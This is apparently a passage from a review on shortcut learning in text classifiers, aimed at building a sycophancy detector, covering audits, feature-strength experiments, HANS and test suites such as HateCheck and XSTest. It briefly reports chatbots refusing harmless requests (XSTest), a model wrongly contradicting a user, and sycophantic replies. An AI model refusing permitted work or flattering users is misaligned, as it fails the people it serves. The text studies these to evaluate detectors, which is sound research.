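An auditor who cannot see the training data can still examine the finished classifier. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor can tell from a classifier's behaviour that it was trained on generated text. (The "artifact" in their title is the classifier, not a pattern in the data.) They expected such a classifier to be more confident about generated text than one trained only on real text.

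In the simplest version of the audit, the auditor submits 200 generated texts and averages the probability the classifier assigns to the correct labels. A high average suggests that the classifier's owner trained it on generated data. To find the threshold for a high average, the auditor trains 20 reference classifiers, ten on real text and ten on data that is partly or wholly generated. Wu and colleagues tested the audit on film reviews, news articles and spam, and it was right 87% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Mixing real text into the training data hardly reduced the audit's accuracy.

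Classifiers evidently pick up something specific to generated text, but this need not be a shortcut. A classifier is likely to be more confident about any familiar kind of text, whether it relies on a cue or on the target property. A sycophancy detector that had learned the right rule from generated replies would therefore probably be more confident about them too. Wu and colleagues also made sure that the classifiers trained on generated text did about as well on real test data as the others, so whatever those classifiers had picked up did little visible harm there.

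Accuracy on the generated queries was a weaker signal than confidence (77% against 87%). Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because both kinds of classifier tend to label generated text correctly, and they think generated classes have clearer boundaries than real ones. If so, even a classifier that never trained on generated text can easily score high on it, which is a concern for anyone who uses such text for testing.

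### Whether classifiers use the cues

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, states the main limit of partial-input audits, which is that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists but not that models use it. The audit classifier must rely on the cue because it sees only part of the input, while a classifier that sees the whole input might not need it.

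Gururangan and colleagues believed that the models of their time relied heavily on the artefacts in SNLI. They divided the test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The drop is large, but the hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons. A model that gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the hard examples, so the best model must have been using the premise a great deal.

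Editing the examples tests more directly whether a model relies on partial input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. The hypothesis kept its cues, so a model that relied on them would have kept predicting the old label. The full-input models could still use the premise, even when the hypothesis strongly signalled a different label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the comparison to more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

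Proebsting and Poliak cite the 2022 result as a limitation of their study, and they leave open how much the artefacts in generated data harm a model trained on it. But the result may be less reassuring for generated data than for SNLI. Without the premise, BERT gets 28% of the examples in the human-written set wrong, and these examples push a model to use the premise during training. In GPT-4's set, BERT gets only 4% wrong. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis suggests that such a small share may have little influence once a network has learned the cue.

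### Finding cues and testing them

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines a data audit with a test of the trained classifier. A language model reads batches of unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. On MultiNLI, this produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The system runs each pattern on a sample of 5,000 examples and keeps those associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the sample. It then selects the ten highest-scoring patterns.

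The test first runs the classifier on examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. If the classifier assigns that label unusually often, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and the system measures how the classifier's output changes. The classifier counts as using the pattern if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label significantly and by more than 3 percentage points. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edited examples still had the correct label.

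BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa only six. Both had trained on the same data, so an audit of the dataset alone could not have predicted this difference. The strength of a pattern in the data was also a poor predictor of whether the models used it. When the two sentences shared more than two words, the odds of entailment were about 3.5 times as high, and removing the overlap lowered the probability of that label by 15 points. When "always" or "every" in the premise met "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, the odds of contradiction were ten times as high, but the test did not show that either model used this pattern. The small sample may explain this result, since the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions and removing it still lowered the probability of that label by 7 points on average.

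Ravuru and Srivastava also tested a classifier of toxic online comments. Removing religious terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by about 67. These figures are upper limits, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. The religious terms are clearly a shortcut, since a comment can mention Muslims without being toxic. But insults often make a comment toxic, so a good classifier should respond to their removal. As with a high z, a person has to decide whether the pattern is part of the target property.

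On film reviews, the patterns were lists of sentiment words such as "superb" and "excellent", and BERT used none of the 13 lists that could be tested. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the label itself. But their edits had to preserve the meaning, so a positive review presumably still contained plenty of praise after the listed words were removed. BERT may depend on positive wording in general without depending on any one list. Testing whether a sycophancy detector relies on warmth would be difficult for the same reason. Removing the exclamation marks from a warm reply leaves the compliments and the sympathy, so the detector's score might hardly change even if it relies on warmth.

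### Cues that an audit misses

An audit can also miss a cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that the pair revealed the label but neither word did so alone. A model given both sentences could label every example correctly from the code words, but premise-only and hypothesis-only classifiers could not detect the cue.

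Their code words are artificial, but word overlap in MultiNLI works the same way. Overlap had the largest effect on the classifiers in Ravuru and Srivastava's test on that dataset, and a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect it without the premise. In the sycophancy data, the generator might match the user's level of formality in flattering replies but not adjust for it in corrections. An auditor who looked only at the replies would find formal and informal ones in both classes.

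UNMASK can find cues that involve both texts, but only if a short piece of code can express them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes style and topic. They also tested whether classifiers use the cues only on classifiers trained on human-written text. Testing whether a detector has learned warmth as a cue requires varying the tone of whole replies while keeping their content the same.

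## Controlled experiments that set a style cue against the property

An experimenter can find out whether a classifier follows tone or content by pairing each tone with one kind of content in training, then reversing the pairs in the test. For the sycophancy detector, this means training only on warm sycophantic and cool honest replies, then testing on warm honest and cool sycophantic ones.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this experiment in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They had Llama 2 rewrite reviews and other short texts in a formal or casual register, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Style correlated with the rating in the training data, and they reversed the correlation in a second test set. BERT and three Llama models all did worse on the reversed set, and the larger models were not reliably more robust.

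### Two cells for training and two for testing

A much larger set of experiments, published in August 2026, set 37 text features against one another in pairs. Some features were mechanical, such as all capitals or a planted nonsense word. Others concerned style (formality, emotional tone, hedging) or content (medical topics, lying, harmful advice). One was sycophancy, which the researchers defined as going along with the user's claim without correcting it. This is almost exactly the property that the detector here targets. The list did not include warmth, but emotional tone and formality are close to it.

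In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It sorted the test passages by language rather than by whether they were code. The researchers could build all four combinations for 663 pairs of features. They trained on each pair twice, the second time with the link reversed (English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 experiments.

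Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages. Each prompt named a topic and the two feature values the passage had to have, and both classes drew on the same topics. A short program added the mechanical features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two features of each passage separately, to check that the passage was in the right cell. The researchers matched the length of passages in the test cells but not in the training cells, so length could have acted as a third cue. It apparently mattered little, because length predicted the winner of a contest only 53% of the time.

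The classifiers were versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. For fine-tuning, the prompt showed the passage, stated that it belonged to category X or category Y, and asked for the letter. It did not indicate which feature the researchers had in mind. They also trained two linear probes, one on the model's activations averaged over the passage and one on those at the last token of the prompt.

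### One strength for each feature

The researchers measured each result in nats, as the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to a class. At 0 nats the classifier is undecided, and at 5 nats it is about 99.3% sure. For features A and B, they averaged the log-odds in favour of A's class over the two test cells to get D(A, B). A positive D(A, B) means that the classifier followed A.

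They then gave each feature a single number, its strength s, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

fits all the pairs as closely as possible. The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way. In an invented example, suppose emotional tone beats sycophancy by 8 nats and beats hedging by 3. The formula then predicts that hedging will beat sycophancy by 5, even if nobody has run that contest.

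To test such predictions, the researchers left out each pair in turn, refitted the strengths on the rest, and used them to predict the winner of that pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. That is a strong result for 37 strengths fitted to 663 pairs, so the winner depends mostly on general properties of the two features and only a little on how they combine.

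Language and leetspeak (writing with digits in place of some letters), which both affect nearly every word, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest. So if sycophancy is perfectly correlated with an ordinary feature of style in the sycophancy detector's training data, the detector will probably rely on the style.

For probes, a feature's strength depended almost entirely on how far the feature shifted the average activations, as the linear derivation predicts. This relationship was weaker for fine-tuned classifiers. Planted words and strings were much stronger than their small effect on the activations would suggest, so a fine-tuned classifier can rely on a single telltale word. Fine-tuned strength correlated more closely with the shift at the last token of the prompt (rank correlation 0.85) than with the shift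 averaged over the passage (0.63).

### A lie in a flat tone

In one experiment, the classifier was trained on emotional lies and unemotional truths, so either emotional tone or lying could distinguish the two classes. Every sentence in one test passage was false. It claimed, in a flat, encyclopaedic tone, that the tides are caused by clockwork engines that an "Emperor Neptune VII" installed beneath the Atlantic in 1812. The classifier put this passage in the class of unemotional truths at 5.6 nats, or about 99.6% confidence. It put an accurate but gushing passage about the human skeleton in the class of emotional lies at 10.4 nats.

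The tides passage came from an experiment on intensity, in which the researchers made the losing feature as blatant as they could. This moved the result for probes by only 0.22 nats on average, when the margins were commonly between 5 and 20 nats, and it changed the winner in one of 663 contests. Fine-tuned classifiers moved by 3.7 nats on average, which was enough to reverse 58% of the near-ties but not the clear defeats. Asking the generator for more extreme sycophancy is therefore unlikely to help a probe detect it much.

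### Naming the property and using a larger model

A developer normally knows the target property and can put it in the prompt. A further experiment added an instruction to sort passages by a named feature and ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, this moved most contests towards the named feature, including most of those where the classifier had favoured the other feature. It had little effect on probes, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The passage activations barely changed, so a probe that averaged them received almost the same input as before.

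The researchers repeated part of the work on Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 16 times as large. With fine-tuning, all the safety-relevant features gained strength, harmfulness by a lot and the others by less, so most remained weak. Naming the feature worked well for all of them, including lying, which had been difficult for the small model. Probes again improved less.

For detecting sycophancy, these results favour a larger fine-tuned model with the definition in its prompt over a probe. Fine-tuning is still unpredictable, though. When two features were similarly strong, about 40% of training runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every passage, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier relied on.

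Which feature a classifier learned also depended on how the features were paired. A classifier trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained with the moods swapped learned confidence. Reversing the pairing of sycophancy and hedging also changed which of the two was learned. A single number per feature cannot represent these reversals, which occurred almost only with fine-tuning.

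### Counterexamples and a third cell

In the main experiments, every training example had both features or neither. The researchers then added counterexamples of both types used in testing, each with only one of the features, and labelled them according to the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training data, for both probes and fine-tuned classifiers.

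This is surprising for probes, since a probe built from class averages should depend only on the shares. It also suggests that generating more replies from the same two prompts could help, as long as the conflict cells are not empty. If 5% of replies fall in those cells, 1,000 replies contain 50 counterexamples and 100,000 contain 5,000. The classifier might learn sycophancy from the larger set even though the split is the same. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory concerned the share of contradicting examples, so the two lines of work are not yet well reconciled.

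The researchers also tried filling one of the two conflict cells completely and testing on the other. For the sycophancy detector, this would mean adding warm honest replies as hard negatives and testing on cool sycophantic ones. Warmth alone no longer fits the training data, but two other rules still do:

- flag every reply that is sycophantic
- flag every reply that is both sycophantic and warm

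The rules "flag sycophantic replies" and "flag replies that are both warm and sycophantic" disagree only on cool sycophantic replies. A classifier that learned the second rule would produce no false alarms on warm honest replies but would miss every cool sycophantic one.

Adding the third cell shifted the classifier towards the intended feature in nearly all of the 663 pairs, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the cue was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. Most of the failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. A developer who adds only warm honest replies therefore still needs to test the detector on cool sycophantic ones, especially because the fix is least reliable for weak features like sycophancy.

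### How reliable these results are

The researchers say that a human designed the experiments and wrote them up, but an automated research system and an AI coding assistant did most of the other work. Nobody reviewed the code in detail, though the researchers read the experimental designs, ran an automated reviewer, and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main figures. They think at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but they put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. They worry most about the pipeline that produced the passages, which they checked only by looking at some of its output.

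The rankings look safer than the results on the third cell and on counterexamples, which have been checked less. The ranking for probes was almost identical in four other models from three families (rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99), and the ranking for fine-tuned classifiers was similar (0.82 to 0.92). When the researchers presented the task as a chat, 91 of 100 contests had the same winner. The main worry is still an error in the passages, which agreement between models can't rule out because it could affect every model in the same way.

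### Generated data and the word-overlap heuristic

In these experiments, researchers deliberately created the link between cue and label, so the results don't show whether a generator strengthens such a link by itself. One attempt to find out used a test set called HANS.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built the HANS dataset to test whether models that judge if one sentence follows from another rely on three faulty rules. Each rule often works but has clear exceptions.

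| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete clause or phrase from the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

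For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each to make the HANS dataset. The four models they tested, all trained on MultiNLI, did well on MultiNLI's test set and nearly perfectly on the HANS examples that fit the rules. On the exceptions, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every example wrong when the two sentences differed only in having subject and object swapped, although other tests had shown that it can tell subjects from objects.

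Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, so it is harder than MultiNLI, but they did equally well on examples that fit the rules and on exceptions. The models' lopsided errors therefore suggest that they relied on the rules, not that they struggled with general difficulty. Training on MultiNLI would encourage reliance on the first rule, since 2,158 of its training examples support that rule and 261 contradict it.

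Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data fixed most of the problem. When McCoy and colleagues left out some types of example, accuracy improved on only some of the omitted types. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow, probably because the hypothesis did not follow in any of the passive examples added to the training data. As with the third cell, a classifier can fit the new examples by learning another narrow rule.

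Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected generated data to make models rely more on the word-overlap rule. They trained Llama-2-7B classifiers on different amounts of MultiNLI, from none to almost all of it. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model to write new MultiNLI examples and had it produce 1.8 million. They then continued training the classifiers on original examples, generated examples, or a deliberately biased selection of generated ones. In the biased selection, every entailment had full word overlap and no other example did.

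Zhang and Pavlick predicted that training on the ordinary generated data would raise accuracy on MultiNLI and lower it on HANS. This happened clearly for only one of the six starting points, a classifier trained on 20,000 examples. The classifier trained on nearly all of MultiNLI also lost a fair amount of accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with more generated data. In most settings, original data helped more, or harmed less, than generated data, but the difference was smaller than they had expected. With the biased selection, accuracy on the overlap exceptions fell towards zero.

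The overlap rates they report help explain this. The next table uses those rates to estimate how many training examples support or contradict the rule in the largest sets, which had 73,080 examples each.

| Training data | Full overlap, entailment | Full overlap, other label |
|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI | about 400 | about 45 |
| Generated | about 940 | about 90 |
| Generated, biased selection | 24,360 | 0 |

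The generator produced full overlap about twice as often as the human writers had, across all labels. In the full pools, 92% of generated examples with full overlap were entailments, compared with 90% of original ones, so the cue was only slightly more reliable. The number of counterexamples also doubled.

### Whether the two results conflict

The feature-strength experiments are compatible with Zhang and Pavlick's null result. The experiments show what a classifier learns when the link between cue and label is perfect, while the null result shows that one generator did not strengthen one particular link very much. When Zhang and Pavlick made the link perfect themselves, their classifiers also followed the cue.

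Unlike the generator in the sycophancy example, theirs had trained on hundreds of thousands of human-written examples, so it had learned to imitate their statistics, including the exceptions. A developer who only prompts a chatbot for sycophantic and honest replies gives it no such statistics to imitate, so the chatbot relies on its own associations with those words. Proebsting and Poliak's prompted models produced much stronger cues than the human writers had.

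HANS tests for word overlap, so it also cannot detect new cues. If Zhang and Pavlick's generator had written about swimming in most of its contradictions, for example, HANS would not have revealed it. Their result is therefore good evidence that generated data do not always amplify existing shortcuts, but weak evidence about which new ones a generator introduces.

### Style cues in misinformation

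In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted cues closer to warmth. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite 16 datasets of true and false texts, such as news stories and rumours, to be positive or negative, formal or informal, or simple or complex in vocabulary. In the training set, they matched each style to a label. In the test set, they reversed the pairing, so if false stories were negative in training, they were positive in the test. They also had Llama imitate young or old writers.

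The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets. The first two rows are detectors trained on the rewritten texts, and the last two are language models prompted without any training on the task.

| Detector | No planted cue | Sentiment | Formality | Vocabulary | Writer's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78% | 9% | 9% | 7% | 73% |
| DeBERTa | 80% | 19% | 7% | 6% | 75% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 59% | 53% | 56% | 57% | 54% |
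| Mistral, prompted | 54% | 52% | 54% | 54% | 55% |

A detector that had learned nothing would get about half of a balanced test right, so detectors with 7% accuracy must have been following the planted cue. Changes to the content cannot explain the drop, since human checkers still judged the truth of the rewritten texts correctly 91% of the time. The results for age are a useful control because experts could hardly tell the "young" texts from the "old" ones. Detectors therefore had little to learn, and their accuracy barely fell.

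Wan and colleagues kept the weights of BERT and DeBERTa fixed and trained only a small network on top. In that respect, these detectors are closer to probes than to fine-tuned classifiers. Three other detectors, designed to resist biases in the data, fell to between 7% and 17% on the three style cues. Even rewriting with general instructions, such as a request to paraphrase, left enough of a trace to bring BERT down to 17%.

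Wan and colleagues also took the detectors trained with the sentiment cue and tested them on two ordinary sentiment datasets. Their accuracy had risen by up to 26.7%, although their training data had no sentiment labels. A developer could run the same check on a sycophancy detector by measuring how well its scores separate warm texts from cool ones in a collection unrelated to false claims.

Wan and colleagues interpret the prompted models' steady results as evidence that these models use deeper meaning. A simpler explanation is that the prompted models were not trained on the training data, so they could not learn a cue from it. They were also poor detectors to begin with, at 54% and 59%, so they had little accuracy to lose.

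As a remedy, Wan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the texts again before both training and testing. Paraphrasing brought accuracy under the vocabulary cue back to between 57% and 68%. Summarising worked best against the sentiment cue, but it raised accuracy only to between 40% and 51%. Summarising presumably removes some of a story's cheerful tone, which paraphrasing preserves.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

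All the trained classifiers so far are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of the label given the text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each label and chooses the label that makes the text most probable. ("Generative" here does not mean that a language model wrote the training data.) Earlier work, mostly on images, had suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

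Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for text in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, an ICML workshop paper. They first compared two small networks of nearly equal size, one generative and one discriminative, on artificial data in which a cue matched the label 90% of the time. The generative network relied on the cue more. They attribute this to its having to model the whole input, including the cue, whereas a discriminative classifier can ignore whatever it does not need for the decision. This seems especially relevant to style, which affects word choice throughout a text.

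Kasa and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite sentences from film reviews in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive sentences were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. In the test set, they assigned the styles at random. They report that accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of style and sentiment was about 27% for BERT, a discriminative classifier, and close to zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2.

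They report overall accuracy of about 90% for both. The test presumably kept the pairing from training, because 27% accuracy on one of the four combinations would limit overall accuracy to about 82% if all four were equally common.

In a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the misleading cues occurred naturally, as mentions of demographic groups such as Muslims or women. Pretrained BERT was 93% accurate overall but 45% accurate on its worst group, and the figures for pretrained GPT-2 were 88% and 33%. A hybrid, which learns to predict the text followed by its label but classifies by predicting only the label, often did better than the purely generative version and sometimes better than BERT.

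The comparison between BERT and GPT-2 is less conclusive than the one between the small networks, because BERT and GPT-2 differ in design and pretraining, and Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed for the text experiments. Still, a developer has no good reason to expect a generative classifier to protect against shortcut learning, and BERT's 27% shows that a discriminative one offers little protection either.

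### Links that nobody planted

Real datasets rarely link a cue to the label as cleanly as these experiments do. In the feature-strength experiments the link was perfect, so the ranking shows which feature a model relies on when both fit the data equally well. With enough counterexamples to the cue, a model can learn to rely on a weak property instead. Zhou and colleagues found that the effect of a cue generally shrank as they loosened its link to the label.

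However, a classifier can learn a shortcut from a cue that doesn't perfectly predict the label. BERT learned the word-overlap rule from MultiNLI even though about one in nine of the relevant examples contradicts it. Proebsting and Poliak's audits suggest that generated data may also be closer than human-written data to the data with planted cues.

Wan and colleagues also looked for links they had not planted, by sorting existing texts so that sentiment was correlated with truth in the training set but not in the test set. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 90% to 31% on Pheme, a set of Twitter threads, but stayed at 100% on a news dataset from Kaggle. A cue may do no harm when the content itself separates the classes easily.

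*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how chatbots, rather than classifiers, can learn links in their training data that developers did not intend. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The paper attributes such errors to incidental correlations in the training data between features of the prompt and a behaviour, in this case contradicting the user.

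The experiments are less informative when the classes differ in several cues at once. When the strength-ranking experiment was extended to six features, the ranking no longer carried over in a simple way, so a developer cannot use the ranking alone to predict which cue a detector will follow.

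## How sets of borderline negatives are built

To find out which cue a detector follows, a developer has to test it after training, for example on borderline negatives such as warm, honest replies. These are easy to write, but it is hard to make sure that a bad score on them reflects a shortcut rather than wrong labels, a badly placed threshold or a detector that is poor at everything.

### The rule and the list of cues

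The developer starts by writing down the rule that separates positives from negatives. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test suite for hate speech detectors, defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or people because they belong to one, and lists the protected characteristics, such as race, religion and disability. The list settles cases that annotators could otherwise argue about. For example, "Artists are parasites to our society" is a clear negative because professions are not on the list.

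A developer can use the rule for sycophancy to label most warm replies, but not all. For example, a reply might compliment the user and talk about Sydney's harbour without saying which city is the capital. The developer can extend the rule to cover such replies or leave them out of the test. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Leaving out contested cases makes the labels more reliable, but the score then doesn't cover those cases, which may be common in real use.

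The developer also needs a list of suspected cues, which can come from audits, experiments and people who have seen detectors fail. For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Several were concerned that moderation systems flag counter speech, where someone quotes a hateful post to condemn it. The interviews and a review of earlier research produced 59 candidate functions, meaning specific kinds of content that a detector should label correctly. HateCheck tests 29 of them.

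For each cue on the list, the developer writes negatives that have it and positives that lack it. If the cue is warmth, the negatives are warm, honest replies and the positives are cool, sycophantic ones. Filling all four cells of the grid with replies to the same false claims helps, because the cells then can't differ in topic or in how obscure the facts are.

### Editing existing texts

A developer can make matched items by changing an existing text just enough to reverse its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to do this with 2,500 film reviews. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In one review, "worst" became "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", and the rating rose from 3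 stars to 8. A training set with such edits added is called counterfactually augmented data, but the edited texts also work as a test.

A small edit can neutralise cues that nobody has listed. In the original reviews, the word "horror" was associated with negative sentiment. An edited review usually keeps the word, so a classifier can't use it to tell the two versions apart. A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews got 80% of original test reviews right but only 51% of edited ones, no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87% to 82%.

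Kaushik and colleagues also removed the passages that the workers had edited and trained classifiers on the remaining text, which fits either label. Three of the five classifiers still labeled 58% to 60% of the original test reviews correctly, so the unedited text contained some cues to the label. The other two, including BERT, scored about 50%.

Edits can leave traces of their own. When two workers edited the same review, the words they changed overlapped by only 26% on average, so there is no single minimal edit, and editors can have their own habits. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. If every honest reply in a test set were an edited version of a sycophantic one, the traces of editing would predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by editing equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

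In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew each dataset well list the phenomena it was meant to cover. The researchers then edited test examples based on that list, usually changing the correct label. A contrast set is a group of such closely related examples. In one film review, a director's efforts "add up to so very little", while in the edited version they come to fruition.

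The researchers did not look at any model's output while editing, because that would have tailored the items to one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. At that rate, a developer could make a few hundred sycophancy items in a week or less.

Text doesn't always read naturally after a small edit. Changing only the last sentence of "You clearly know your geography! Yes, it's Sydney" gives "You clearly know your geography! But it's Canberra", which is a valid borderline negative but an odd thing to say. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and use a language model to make larger ones. Larger edits allow more natural and varied text, but each additional change can introduce another cue.

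### Templates

HateCheck relies mostly on templates, which are sentences with a gap for the name of a group. "I hate [group]" is a positive, and "I love [group]" is its matched negative. Röttger and colleagues wrote 460 templates and filled them with the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, to produce 3,495 cases. They wrote another 406 individually. Of HateCheck's 29 functions, 18 cover kinds of hateful content and 11 cover harmless content that resembles it.

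Each function has its own score, so a developer can see which kinds of borderline negative a classifier gets wrong. Perspective, a commercial detector from Google Jigsaw, correctly classified 98% of the cases with harmless swearing but only 4% of those with negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die". A developer could not have seen this difference from its average over all harmless cases, which was 48%.

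Templates also allow exact comparisons between words. One BERT detector classified 35% of the template cases about women correctly and 69% to 74% of those about each other group, although the sentences differed only in the group they named. A similar template for sycophancy could keep the same correction and precede it with "Great question!", "I can see why you'd think that" or nothing.

However, templates produce short, similar texts. HateCheck's cases average nine words, and few real posts or chatbot replies are so simple. A template also may not work in another language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, drops the tests on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

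### Safe prompts with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of matched items to chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. In each type, the alarming word is harmless for a different reason. For instance, the word may have a second meaning, or the question may be about a video game or a historical event.

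Röttger and colleagues then edited the safe questions as little as possible to make them unsafe. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) became one about killing a person. They included the unsafe questions because a chatbot that complied with every request would get a perfect score on the safe questions alone. There are only 200 unsafe questions because, in the types about discrimination and privacy, each one corresponds to two safe questions.

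Some of the labels are disputable. For example, Röttger and colleagues label requests for fictional characters' private information, such as James Bond's social security number, as safe. But they describe this type of question as contrived and accept that a company might refuse it to be strict about privacy. A refusal could then come from a deliberate policy rather than a shortcut, so a developer who borrows a test suite needs to check that its labels follow the same rule as their own detector.

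### Mining real text

A developer can also search existing text for examples that contradict the patterns a model has learned. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, compare three ways of finding them:

- choose examples that a model keeps getting wrong during training
- choose examples that a partial-input classifier gets wrong
- group the examples that a trained model represents similarly, and choose those whose label is in the minority within their group

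None of these methods requires a list of suspected cues. With the grouping method, for example, a developer might find pairs of questions that share most of their words but differ in meaning, even if nobody had suspected word overlap as a cue.

Reif and Schwartz compared the examples mined by the grouping method with hand-made tests. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI got 72% right on the mined examples and 78% on HANS, the test of word-overlap rules. On HANS, nearly all its errors were on examples where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. The mined examples exposed failures that HANS was not designed to find. The model made errors on them with all three labels, and got only 51% right where the hypothesis does follow, compared with almost 100% on HANS.

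However, mined examples are chosen because they are difficult or unusual for a model, and a shortcut is only one possible reason for that. Some may be ambiguous or mislabeled, so people should relabel them. Mined examples also have no matched partners, and there may not be enough of them. In the datasets that Reif and Schwartz used, they made up 13% to 21% of the test data.

For the sycophancy detector, a developer could search real chat logs for warm replies to mistaken users and have people judge which ones correct the user. These replies would be more natural than edited or templated ones, and they would not share the patterns of the model that generated the training data, unless the same model wrote them.

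### Labelling and disputed items

The person who wrote a reply as an example of honesty is a poor judge of whether it is honest. Other people should label the items in random order, without knowing which class or cue the writer intended. For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues trained ten annotators and had five of them label each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers dropped the other 22 cases and every case from the same templates, to keep the groups equal in size. This removed 173 cases and left 3,728.

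Kaushik and colleagues checked their edited film reviews themselves and rejected about 2%. They also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI. A different set of workers checked the labels on these pairs, with three votes on each, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the SNLI data.

Dropping disputed items makes the labels more reliable, but it can also make the test easier. Suppose the developer writes 230 warm honest replies, the annotators disagree about 30 of them, and the detector flags 24 of those 30 and 60 of the other 200. The false-positive rate is 30% without the disputed replies and 37% with them. The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, since some disputed replies may really be sycophantic. The developer should report both figures and the number of replies dropped from each cell.

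A detector could do badly on the finished test simply because the items are hard, so people should take it too. Gardner and colleagues had researchers answer original and edited examples that others had written. On film reviews, the researchers got 94% right on both the originals and the edited versions, so general difficulty can't explain why BERT did worse on the edited reviews. On a reading comprehension dataset, their score fell from 95% to 88%, so general difficulty could explain part of a model's drop there.

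### Cues within the test set

A cue should not predict the label within the stress test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, December 2025) checks this for a contrast set written by language models. The check starts with a list of two-word phrases that strongly predict a label in SNLI. For example, "Nobody is" appears in 1,784 hypotheses in the training data, all of them contradictions.

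GPT-5-mini rewrote the premise of each selected pair so that the label changed, and left the hypothesis unchanged. Two language models then judged each new pair, and Román Jaimes kept only the pairs that both approved. The resulting test set contains 468 original pairs and 468 rewritten ones. The table gives the share of contradictions among hypotheses that contain each phrase.

| Phrase | Original training data | Contrast set |
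|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | 100% | 50% |
| "nobody has" | 100% | 50% |
| "no one" | 93% | 50% |
| "is sleeping" | 86% | 50% |

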